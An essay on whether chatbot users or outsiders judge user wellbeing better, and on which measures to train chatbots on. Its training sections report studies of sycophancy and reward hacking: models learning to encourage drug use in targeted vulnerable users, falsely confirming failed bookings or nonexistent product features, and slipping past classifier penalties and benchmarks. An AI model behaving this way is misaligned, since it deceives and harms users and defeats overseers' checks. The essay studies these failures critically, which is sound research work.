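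The next argument is about adaptive preferences, wishes that people have adjusted to what they can get. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster named the problem after the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. Amartya Sen's best-known evidence comes from a 1944 survey near Calcutta, a year after the Bengal famine. Almost half of the widowers said their health was poor or indifferent, but only 2.5% of the widows did, although widows were an especially deprived group. Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), describes malnourished women in southern India who did not think their conditions were unhealthy until they learned otherwise from a government programme.

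Applied to an isolated chatbot user, the argument is:

1. People who can't have something often stop wanting it.
2. If they are content for that reason, their contentment doesn't show that they are well off without it.
3. An isolated user is content with a chatbot for that reason.
4. So his contentment doesn't show that he is well off.

The second step is too sweeping. The dialysis patients had adapted too, and their good moods were presumably real. Adaptation can make someone feel better, or it can lower the standard by which she describes her condition. Only a lowered standard makes her report misleading. Sen's widows were describing their health, which a doctor can examine, so his example is better evidence that people misreport facts about themselves than that they misreport their feelings.

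The third step needs evidence about the particular user. Elster observes that if a person is free not to do something, necessity can't have shaped their wish to do it. So if a man could easily see friends and still prefers his chatbot, the argument doesn't apply to him. If he has nobody to see, we can learn little from his preference until he has a real alternative. Nussbaum's own remedy is to give people opportunities and let them decide whether to use them, and she notes that someone with plenty of food can still choose to fast.

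The last argument is about deception. Sumner describes a woman who has been happy for years because she believes, wrongly, that her partner is devoted to her. When she finds out, she may accept that she felt happy and still deny that her life was going well. The argument runs:

1. A person's contentment can depend on a false belief.
2. Someone content for that reason is worse off than she thinks.
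3. An outsider can sometimes see that the belief is false.
4. So an outsider can sometimes see that a contented person is worse off than she thinks.

Hedonists will reject the second claim, since they think the deception hurts her only if it makes her feel worse at some point. People who would refuse Nozick's experience machine will find the claim more plausible. But even they shouldn't count every mistake as a harm. If a man enjoys his chatbot a little more because he thinks a Canadian company makes it, he is hardly badly off if the company is actually American.

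### Informed, and the person's own

Sumner's theory offers a way to decide which mistakes count. He thinks wellbeing is authentic happiness: a person is well off if she is satisfied with her life and her satisfaction is informed and autonomous. It is informed if she isn't missing any facts that would change her verdict, and autonomous if it comes from her own values, which nobody has manipulated her into holding. Others should accept what she says unless there is some reason to think one of these conditions fails.

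This gives outsiders a limited role. The friend can tell the woman that her chatbot blames whoever isn't part of the conversation. If she is just as satisfied after hearing this, he can no longer object that she lacks information, even if he would hate such a chatbot himself.

*Authentic Happiness* (2010) objects that Sumner's conditions lead to an extreme form of subjectivism. If the person's own priorities decide which facts matter, someone who doesn't care about truth can pass the test while being wrong about almost everything. Haybron (2008), in *Happiness, the self and human flourishing*, bases wellbeing on the fulfilment of a person's nature, including her emotional nature. On that view, a sociable person who had talked himself into solitude could presumably be missing something even if he approved of his life.

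An ordinary life satisfaction question doesn't test either of Sumner's conditions. To test the first, researchers could ask people in advance which facts about their chatbot use would matter to them. They could then show those facts, such as weekly hours or how often the chatbot had disagreed with them, to a randomly chosen half and something irrelevant to the rest. If the informed users rated their satisfaction at 5.1 out of 7 on average and the others at 5.8, about 0.7 points of satisfaction depended on not knowing those facts. Some of that difference might be momentary embarrassment, so the researchers should ask again some weeks later.

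Autonomy is harder to test. A questionnaire could ask whether someone chose the chatbot when he could have been with other people, whether he wanted friends more before he began using it, and whether he feels able to stop. But if months of conversation have changed what he values, he will use the new values to answer. Answers he gave before he started using the chatbot would help, as would a comparison with people randomly assigned a different one.

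### Three cases

The first case comes from CP24's *It's just been my best friend* (2026), which quotes a man named Kitchen who lives in a small town where he knows nobody. He says he is likely addicted to chatbots but doesn't see the relationship negatively, and calls it "the very best thing" for someone in his position. He says it might hurt him one day and that he doesn't really care.

Kitchen's word is good evidence that the conversations comfort him. It is weaker evidence that nothing else would serve him better, and he doesn't claim that. He says that he needed help and there was none, whereas someone with sour grapes would say he had never needed any. Elster's fox is more like a woman who told Yuan and colleagues that she no longer saw the need for friends because Replika was enough. A woman in Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* is in a similar position to Kitchen. She turned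 to Claude for its patience after her mother died, but she said the fundamental problem was having no friends or family to confide in. Both she and Kitchen seem to know that they are making the best of bad options, so Sumner would probably accept what they say about their satisfaction. An outsider could still be right that they need company, and could help by offering some.

The word "addict", which Kitchen uses for himself, is less informative than it seems. The 12-study review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* that Dolan describes found too little evidence to speak of addiction, and it places people's involvement with chatbots and robots on a wide spectrum. Yan (2026), in *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, says that terms such as attachment, problematic use and dependence refer to different processes. *A scoping review on the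 mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* mentions a questionnaire on which 76% of 1,000 users showed light to moderate dependence, so the label applies to too many users to identify those in trouble.

The editorial *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* offers a more useful test. It accepts that a bond with an AI can support a person's life, and treats the bond as a concern when adapting it repeatedly becomes difficult and has serious consequences. In Kitchen's case, that would mean asking what happens when the service goes down or a neighbour invites him over, and he can answer both questions himself.

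In the second case, which is invented, a man has talked to a chatbot for weeks and now believes that he alone has been chosen to reveal a secret law of physics. He has never been happier. He is right about how he feels, and a hedonist would have to count his happiness as good for him. But whether the law is real doesn't depend on his feelings or anybody's ideals, and a physicist can judge that better than he can.

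The man seems not to meet Sumner's first condition, because he would presumably be less satisfied if he knew the truth. But researchers can't test this by telling him, as they could with someone who merely lacked the information, because he won't believe them. His mood could also be part of an illness, in which case it may be a poor guide to how he will feel next month. *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* cites a case of new psychosis that coincided with immersive chatbot use, though it describes the evidence as limited.

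Mill's example of permissible interference fits this case fairly well. If someone is about to cross an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, others may pull him back, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. If there is time, and the danger isn't certain, they should warn him and let him decide. A chatbot that stops confirming the man's discovery interferes less than either, so the argument against paternalism is a weak reason for the chatbot to keep agreeing with him. It is a stronger reason not to lock him out of his account. If he is about to spend the family's savings on his mission, the choice no longer mainly affects him, and the argument doesn't cover it.

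A religious calling would be harder to judge. If the man had become convinced that he was meant to look after homeless people, an outsider might find this odd but be unable to point to a false belief. In that case, the outsider should be much slower to call him misled.

In the third case, also invented, a woman shows a chatbot the novel she is writing, and it tells her that the first hundred pages are dull. She is upset and presses thumbs-down. Six months later, after cutting those pages, she is glad the chatbot was honest. Both judgments are hers, so the second doesn't show that outsiders judge better than users. Her thumbs-down may have accurately reflected how miserable she felt that evening, but she now knows how the rewriting went and can better judge whether the criticism was useful.

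Her later verdict isn't certain either. She may be telling herself that the pain was worth it, and she can't compare her book with the one she would have written after gentler advice. Her gratitude also doesn't show that honest criticism is generally good for writers. Suppose the chatbot gives 100 people equally blunt comments, and 40 are later grateful, 40 don't care and 20 give up writing. The 20 who give up will be the hardest to find for a follow-up survey. An outsider who defends bluntness by predicting that users will be grateful later has to find out how many of them are.

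Some users later make the same criticism of flattery that an outsider would. One American told Anthropic that Claude had reinforced a distorted view of family problems and should have been more critical. A user in South Korea confided in Claude during a strained friendship instead of talking to the friend, lost the friend, and later called it "a stupid choice". By then, both users knew more than anyone had during the conversations.

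### What people think of other people's chatbots

Most people with opinions about chatbots and loneliness have never read a lonely person's chats. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness*, report a Pew survey of 3,488 American adults from June 2026. In it, 39% said chatbots do more to hurt people who use them for support with loneliness, and 19% said they do more to help. The figures were 36% and 17% for depression, and 29% and 22% for stress. About three in ten weren't sure, which is reasonable given how little the trials have settled.

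The answers depended on who was judging. On loneliness, 43% of white adults said chatbots hurt and 16% said they help, while among English-speaking Asian adults 25% said they hurt and 37% said they help. Everyone answered the same question about the same users, so the difference must come from the judges. They may have different ideals of companionship, as we would expect from the second argument for users, or they may know different people who use chatbots.

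More contact with chatbots doesn't seem to make people more positive about them. Adults under 30 are the most likely to get emotional support from chatbots, with one in five doing so, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026). But 49% of adults under 30 said that chatbots do more to hurt than help lonely people, compared with 32% of those 65 and over. The older group's figure was lower mainly because they were less sure. Among people who answered either hurt or help, 68% of those under 30 and 74% of those 65 and over said hurt.

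People sound different when they talk about themselves. Two small polls on the same day in May 2026 asked Americans how chatbots had affected them:

| Question | Better or help | Worse or hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on other people who use chatbots for loneliness (Pew) | 19% | 39% |
| Effect on own loneliness (Verasight) | 10% | 5% |
| Effect on own sense of social connection (Verasight) | 10% | 16% |

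In Verasight's *For many users, AI chatbots don't affect loneliness* (2026), 45% of people reported no change and 40% had never talked to a chatbot, so three-quarters of those who had talked to one thought it made no difference to their loneliness. This doesn't contradict the Pew survey, because most of these users probably weren't seeking company, and lonely people who do seek it may fare worse. In Verasight's *For many users, AI chatbots don't change their sense of social connection* (2026), more people thought chatbots had worsened their sense of connection than improved it, so users don't simply defend the product. All the figures in the table are also opinions about cause and effect.

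In December 2025, Claude interviewed 80,508 of its users in 159 countries, and many expressed both hope and worry about the same use of AI. Sixteen percent described emotional support as a benefit, and 12% raised emotional dependence as a harm. Anthropic reports that those who valued the support were three times as likely to fear dependence. Since 22% raised at least one, about 6% must have raised both, compared with an expected 2% if the two were unrelated. Some users who value the support therefore also recognize the risk. But more than half of those who valued it did not mention dependence, and a person can worry about dependence without being able to tell whether it is happening to her.

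The interview probably encouraged some of this overlap. Claude first asked about people's hopes and then how AI might develop in ways that went against them, which prompts people to name the downside of what they have just praised. Anthropic points out that the overlap varied from 1.6 to 3 times across the five pairs of benefits and harms it studied, so the order of the questions can't explain all of it. People who talk at length about their feelings may also overlap more because they have more chances to mention both. People who had already quit because they felt dependent were unlikely to be in the sample.

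Users admit to other problems too. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports a May 2026 survey in which 39% of American users of language models said they were growing too dependent on them for answers, and 22% said they had felt manipulated. Users who admit such things are hard to dismiss as dupes. But the 22% leaves out anyone who was manipulated without noticing.

### Authority by outcome

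Neither side's arguments justify giving one person the last word on everything. They support a starting point for each kind of question, and some idea of what should change it:

| Question about the woman | Whose answer to start from | What should change it |
|---|---|---|
| How does she feel now? | Hers | Strong signs of a feeling she has missed |
| How has the past month felt? | Hers | Her own mood ratings from that month |
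| Is she satisfied with her life? | Hers | Learning something that changes her verdict |
| Did the chatbot make her less lonely? | Nobody's with confidence | Trials with people like her |
| Is what it told her true? | Whoever has the best evidence | Better evidence |
| How has it affected her sister? | Her sister's | What the sister couldn't know |

The woman's authority is strongest in the first row and weakens as the questions move away from her own feelings, but this doesn't automatically give outsiders more authority. A clinician reading her chats is also guessing about whether the chatbot made her less lonely.

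Whether the user or an outsider is the better judge of a fact depends on the fact. A doctor should overrule a user on whether a mole is dangerous. But a woman who tells a chatbot about a quarrel with her sister may know more than any reader of her chats about what the sister said at their father's funeral. The sister has first-person authority on how the quarrel feels to her, and neither the woman nor the chatbot has asked her.

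## Which measure to train a chatbot on

A chatbot's training target is the score or standard that a company trains it to do well on. A slightly misleading measure will make a study's result slightly wrong, but it can do much more damage as a training target, because training changes the chatbot in whatever way raises the score, including ways that exploit the measure's mistakes. For example, a thumbs-up may be a decent sign that an ordinary conversation went well, but it becomes a worse sign once a company has spent months training the chatbot to earn it.

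### From ratings to rewards

The usual method starts with people reading two replies to the same message and picking the better one. A second model, called a preference model, learns to score replies so that the scores predict people's choices. The standard formula is:

chance that people pick A over B = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

Replies with equal scores each win half the time, and a reply that scores 1 point higher wins 73% of the time. The chatbot then writes new replies, the preference model scores them, and training makes the chatbot more likely to write the kinds of reply that score high.

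A preference model can score millions of replies that nobody has read, but it learns only from what raters could judge when comparing replies. Suppose a woman tells a chatbot about a quarrel with her sister, and 73% of raters prefer a reply that blames the sister to one that asks what the sister might say. The model will score the blaming reply about one point higher in log-odds, regardless of whether the sisters speak again.

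Companies combine several rewards. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists considerations for training ChatGPT, including whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with the company's written principles, and whether users like them. The chatbot's behaviour depends on the weight given to each.

### Immediate approval

Users' momentary ratings are free and plentiful, and they come from the people the chatbot is supposed to help. They show whether a reply was clear and kind and whether it answered the question. According to OpenAI, a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

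Users can't rate consequences that haven't happened yet or mistakes they haven't noticed. Their early ratings also overstate how much they will like a warm chatbot a few weeks later. So a chatbot can get high ratings by agreeing with people, making their plans sound promising or hiding its own failures.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by language models. In one setting, users told the chatbot they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and approved if it supported the plan. In another, the chatbot tried to book a trip for users, who couldn't see that the booking tool had failed.

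After a few rounds of training, the chatbot was encouraging drug use and telling users that failed bookings had gone through. The encouragement isn't very surprising, since the researchers had designed users who rewarded it. But they then made only 2% of the users like this, and described those users as gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. The chatbot learned to encourage the 2% and still gave everyone else sensible advice.

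Such a problem would be hard to notice because the chatbot's average rating would look excellent. Someone who read 100 randomly chosen conversations would have a 13% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user, and would otherwise usually see only two or three.

Nobody has shown that real users would have the same effect, and the models were small by today's standards (the largest had 27 billion parameters). But the result requires only that a few users reward bad replies and that the chatbot can recognise those users from what they write. A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations has more information to recognise them by.

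Williams and colleagues point out that paid raters have one advantage over users: the chatbot usually has no information about the individual rater. It can still learn to write replies that fool raters in general, but it can't tailor its flattery to each one. This argument for third-party judgment doesn't depend on outsiders being wiser than users.

### The April 2025 update

Five months later, OpenAI had a related problem with real users. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April.

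The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company had first explained, in a statement reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

This is good evidence that a large company can make a chatbot more sycophantic by accident, but weaker evidence about how much the thumbs ratings contributed. The update also changed how ChatGPT used memory and recent information, and in some cases memory had made sycophancy worse too. OpenAI's account includes no experiment that tested the changes separately. To isolate the effect of the thumbs ratings, OpenAI would have to compare two models that were identical except that only one was trained with the ratings as a reward.

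### Rewarding honesty and harmlessness too

A company can train a chatbot to do more than win approval. Anthropic has trained preference models to favour replies that are helpful, honest and harmless, and Sharma and colleagues tested whether such a model would discourage disempowerment.

Researchers had Claude write 3,600 conversations in which the user's last message invited a disempowering reply, for instance by asking the chatbot to confirm a claim or decide what to do. They kept the 360 most likely to get one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each, and a larger Claude model marked the replies that supported disempowerment. For example, a direct verdict on a user's moral question would count as supporting disempowerment, but a reply that helped her think about her own values would not.

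The researchers then chose the reply with the highest preference score from groups of different sizes, up to all 32. Choosing from a larger group imitates stronger training. The share of chosen replies that were disempowering stayed about the same as the groups grew. It would have fallen if the preference model had reliably penalised such replies.

Suppose 70% of the replies to a message are disempowering. A preference model that ignores whether replies are disempowering will choose a disempowering one 70% of the time, however many it chooses from. A model that avoids disempowering replies whenever it can will choose one from a set of 32 only if all 32 are disempowering, which would happen about once in 90,000 times if the replies were independent.

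A preference model that is neutral on disempowerment on average is a better training measure than users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because users rated conversations with disempowerment potential more highly. But it won't correct a chatbot that already gives too many verdicts, and in some cases it scored a disempowering reply above a better one.

The result applies to artificial conversations that the researchers selected for being difficult. Their grader also sometimes judged two replies differently for no apparent reason, which could hide a weak preference in either direction. Some of the replies it marked as disempowering may have been good. If a man asks whether it was wrong to read his daughter's diary, "Yes, and you should tell her" may help him more than a question about his values.

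### Ratings after the consequences

When someone rates advice immediately, part of the rating is a prediction. The woman who gives a thumbs-up to a message for her sister is partly guessing how her sister will respond, and the chatbot may have influenced that guess. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tried to solve this by collecting ratings after the outcome. The difference is roughly:

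immediate rating = how the user expects things to turn out after talking to the chatbot

hindsight rating = how things turned out

A chatbot can get a higher rating by making a television sound better than it is, but not if the user rates the advice after seeing the television, because exaggeration doesn't improve the picture.

The researchers trained shopping chatbots that knew the features of three products, while the customer had to ask about them. A larger language model played the customer and compared the service of two chatbots, either immediately after choosing a product or after learning whether it met the customer's requirement. Training on the immediate ratings raised simulated satisfaction but reduced the real benefit to customers to below zero. One of these chatbots falsely told a customer who needed an 8K screen that two of the televisions had one. Training on the later ratings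 raised both satisfaction and benefit.

Two hundred people then tried chatbots trained in the two ways:

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after deciding (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the customer (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Benefit was −1 for a product that didn't meet the requirement, 0 for buying nothing, between 0 and 1 for a suitable product that cost more than necessary, and 1 for the cheapest suitable product. The researchers measured regret by whether buyers returned the product.

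A company that looked only at immediate ratings would have found the two chatbots equally good. The same users rated them differently later, once they knew what they had got from them, so no outsider had to overrule the users' judgment.

Hindsight will probably help less with wellbeing, since few of life's outcomes are as clear as whether a television has an 8K screen. Letting people follow bad advice about their families to collect ratings would also be slow and sometimes cruel. Liang and colleagues avoid this in training by having a language model simulate the outcomes. They argue that a simulator's mistakes give the chatbot no reason to deceive anyone, because the chatbot's claims can't influence the simulated outcome.

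That is an advantage, but the chatbot would still learn to give bad advice if the simulator made consistent mistakes. For example, if the simulator wrongly predicted that confronting a relative usually eases tension, the chatbot would learn to recommend confrontation.

Another problem is that some people never find out they were misled. Sharma and colleagues found that most users who had adopted false beliefs validated by Claude expressed continued belief rather than regret. A user who thinks he has discovered a secret law of physics may still rate his chatbot highly a month later. A chatbot could therefore score well on later ratings by being so convincing that its users never change their minds. It could also score well by recommending choices, such as staying in an adequate job, that people rarely regret because they never see the alternative.

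### Wellbeing scales

Loneliness and mood scales measure how a user is doing, which is much closer to what a company should care about than whether she liked a reply. Flattery alone isn't enough to improve her score. But one chatbot has only a small effect on most people's lives, so detecting it takes a very large study.

Suppose a company wants to know whether a new model changes average loneliness by 0.05 standard deviations. That is small, but any average effect of warmth on emotional health in the trial by Kirk and colleagues was probably no larger. The company randomly assigns people to the old or new model, uses a two-sided test at the 5% level, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the change if it is real. The two requirements add the numbers 1.96 and 0.84 to the standard formula:

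people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.05² ≈ 6,300

If starting scores correlate with final scores at 0.8, adjusting for them reduces the required sample to about 2,300 people per group. But if only 28% of people answer the second questionnaire, as in Anthropic's survey of Claude users, the company has to start with about 8,100 per group. A service with millions of users could run a study of this size for each major release.

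The same method is impractical for rewarding individual replies. If each person gets 300 replies in a month, and together they produce the change of 0.05, an average reply accounts for 1/300 of it. The required sample grows with the inverse square of the effect size, so testing one reply would take 90,000 times as many people, or more than 500 million per group. Some replies matter far more than average, such as one that persuades someone to see a doctor, but the company wouldn't know in advance which ones. Wellbeing scales are therefore much better for checking whole models than for rewarding single replies.

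Training a chatbot on self-reports can also go wrong. The chatbot could improve people's answers by lowering their standards, for example by telling a lonely man that nobody his age has friends. It could also raise the average score by driving unhappy users away. If 10% of users score 30 on the WHO-5 and the rest score 65, the average is 61.5. If the unhappy users leave, it rises to 65 although nobody feels any better. A company can guard against this by randomly assigning people at the start and following up everyone, including those who stop using the chatbot.

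### Penalties from classifiers

A classifier can check every reply within seconds and penalise the chatbot for something specific, such as agreeing with a user that her neighbours are spying on her. This is useful for harms that users don't notice. But a classifier scores only the text of the conversation, so if a woman cancels dinner with her friends to keep chatting and doesn't mention it, the classifier wouldn't penalise a kind reply to her.

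Penalties also affect harmless conversations. When a harm is rare, half or more of a classifier's flags can be false alarms, and the chatbot learns from those too. It may become evasive with anyone who mentions a difficult relative, because it can avoid penalties by never discussing feelings.

Sharma and colleagues' grader sometimes judged two replies with identical advice differently because one added a phrase like "but you know best". A chatbot trained to avoid the grader's penalties could easily learn to add such a phrase while still telling the woman that her sister is toxic and that she should cut off contact.

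To try to fix the problems they had created, Williams and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini identify harmful conversations, then either removed these from the training data or used them as examples of what not to do. This often reduced harm, but no version of the method was clearly the best. In the booking setting, the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings but began talking people out of their trips, asking, for instance, if they really wanted to go to New York in this weather. GPT-4o-mini often missed this subtler behaviour.

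In the drug-use setting, the classifier recognised most of the harmful replies, but the chatbot still learned to produce them, apparently from borderline replies that the classifier let through. A more accurate classifier would therefore be of limited help, because users would still reward the chatbot for going as far as the classifier allows.

### Guides written by experts

A grading guide lists what a good reply should contain or avoid. For a user who says the chatbot is her only friend, clinicians might write that the reply should take her loneliness seriously, ask about people she used to be close to, and not claim to love her. A language model can then score millions of replies against the list.

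Guides let companies use knowledge that most users lack, and critics can read a guide and object to it, which they can't do with the numbers inside a preference model. But a guide covers only what its writers thought of, and they may take a side in a dispute that the profession hasn't settled. The psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study, for instance, disagreed about whether safety or keeping the person engaged should come first. If only one of them had written the guide, the graders using it might agree almost perfectly, but a chatbot trained on their grades would learn that psychiatrist's priorities.

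A chatbot can also satisfy a scoring guide mechanically, by giving everyone a sentence of sympathy, a question about friends and a suggestion to see a therapist. If ten items count equally, a reply can score 90% while missing the one that mattered, such as noticing that the user has stopped taking her medication. Clinicians can give that item more weight, but only if they foresee the case.

### Principles about long-term interests

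Companies also write general principles for situations that no list covers. They use these principles to generate training examples and to judge replies. The principles can include criteria that no quick rating captures, such as whether a person would approve of a conversation after thinking it over.

In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists five values, including faithfulness to human intent, human agency and care. Agency here means people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), and care includes attention to the circumstances of everyone affected.

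*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which the Spec warns against two opposite mistakes. A model that optimises for "immediate approval" fails people in situations they didn't anticipate, but one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" is paternalistic. OpenAI's example is an angry email that the user might regret sending. ChatGPT can raise that possibility and help the user think about it, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of regret as the user's decision. So ChatGPT could ask the woman how her sister will read the message, and she could still send it.

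Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, has a similar aim. It says Claude should consider a person's long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, without being paternalistic. People may rely on Claude in ways they would endorse on reflection, and Claude may give emotional support while caring whether they have other sources of it. Mowshowitz thinks the two companies differ more in method than in aim, since OpenAI relies on principles and rules of action while Anthropic emphasises character.

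Scoring replies against principles is difficult because someone has to decide what a given user would endorse on reflection. In training, that is usually a language model or a person who has never met the user, and either may apply their own ideals instead of the user's. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in OpenAI's Spec have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. An example about a friendship that is comforting but one-sided would be more useful than one about a furious email.

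A chatbot could also learn to talk about users' long-term interests without serving them. When Williams and colleagues had their models reason before replying, the models almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's wellbeing. The researchers had not trained this reasoning directly, and it may not reflect what caused the replies. But the finding shows that a concerned tone is poor evidence of good advice.

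### Aims and outcomes

A published principle is evidence of what a company wants its chatbot to do, but the chatbot may not follow it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), dated two weeks before the sycophantic update, explicitly discouraged sycophancy but acknowledged that the company's models did not yet fully follow the Spec. According to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), OpenAI made a similar admission about the October 2026 version and said it was exploring new training methods to help its models learn the principles.

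*SpecEval* (2025) tested how well 16 models from six developers follow their developers' guidelines. It covered more than 100 statements about how the models should behave and found gaps in compliance of up to 20%. The developers' own models graded the replies, which makes the test fairly lenient, since a model that applies a principle wrongly when writing a reply may make the same mistake when grading one.

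Even a model with perfect compliance might not make anyone better off. In October 2025, OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models. Such tests grade replies to users who seem too attached to the chatbot. They can show that a new model is less likely to encourage a user to give up on her friends, but not whether users see their friends more. OpenAI would have to follow users over time to find that out, preferably after randomly assigning them to different models.

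### Combining scores

Since every target has faults, companies combine them, and the result can depend heavily on the weights. Suppose users give reply A 0.8 out of 1 and outsiders give it 0.3, while reply B gets 0.6 from users and 0.7 from outsiders. If w is the weight on users' approval, the combined scores are:

A = 0.8w + 0.3(1 − w)

B = 0.6w + 0.7(1 − w)

A wins if its lead among users, 0.2w, is larger than B's lead among outsiders, 0.4(1 − w). That happens when w is more than two-thirds. At a weight of 0.6, B wins 0.64 to 0.60, and at 0.7, A wins 0.65 to 0.63.

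A company can cross this threshold without intending to. Suppose it starts with one approval score and one outsider score, equally weighted, so B wins. It then adds a reward for positive ratings and another for returning the next day, each with the same weight as the original two, and both happen to score the replies as users do. Approval now effectively has three-quarters of the weight, and A wins. Either addition alone would have produced a tie. OpenAI described something similar in April 2025, when changes that had each looked beneficial may have tipped the balance together.

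The weights also mean little unless both sets of scores are equally spread out. If the outsiders had the same opinions but avoided extreme scores, they might give A 0.45 and B 0.55. A would then win with any weight on approval above one-third.

With an average, enough approval can also make up for any fault. Companies could instead set a minimum, for example by rejecting any reply that outsiders score below 0.5 and choosing the one users like best from the rest. B is then chosen, and the weights no longer matter. But if outsiders' scores are mostly noise, a minimum rejects good replies at random. A minimum makes the most sense for questions on which outsiders have better evidence, such as whether a drug is safe, and the least for questions such as whether a joke cheered someone up.

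### Checks kept out of training

However a company combines its measures, it needs to check whether the chatbot has learned to help or only to score well. It can't learn much about this from a measure it used in training. Before OpenAI launched its April 2025 update, for example, it gave the new version to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between replies and how much they used it. The results were good, as one would expect for a model that had just been trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

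OpenAI also had a more independent check from expert testers, some of whom said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, although they didn't specifically identify sycophancy. The company had no sycophancy test among its launch checks and went with the users' reactions, which it later called the wrong decision. It has since committed to including sycophancy in its checks and to blocking launches over behaviour problems even when user tests look good.

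A test can lose its value even if the company never uses that exact test in training. Williams and colleagues mixed standard safety examples into their training data to try to prevent harmful behaviour. Even when these examples made up as much as three-quarters of the data, they did little to stop the chatbot from encouraging vulnerable users. They did improve its results on safety benchmarks, so anyone who relied on the benchmarks would have thought the problem was shrinking.

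A test kept separate from training can still miss problems if it covers the wrong situations. Scores on sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks often barely changed when training with simulated users made the chatbot behave badly, and they didn't change at all when it targeted only 2% of users. The researchers recommend carefully reading flagged conversations of the kind the chatbot saw in training. For a wellbeing check, that would mean including isolated or easily led users, since an average over all users will hide the effects on them.

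A check also becomes less reliable with repeated use. Suppose a company trains 20 equally good models and releases the one with the best wellbeing score. If random error in the scores has a standard deviation of 0.02, the winner will on average look about 0.04 better than the others by luck alone. The company should test the winner again on new people before it claims an improvement. If it keeps adjusting a model until the model passes, it is in effect slowly training on the test.

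Wellbeing scales are a natural measure to keep out of training and use as a check, since they are too slow and noisy for rewarding single replies. Follow-up questions about regret could be another check, if the company doesn't also train on hindsight ratings. If it trains on a guide, it could ask clinicians who didn't help write the guide to read whole conversations. These clinicians may share some of the writers' mistakes, but the chatbot hasn't been trained on their judgments.
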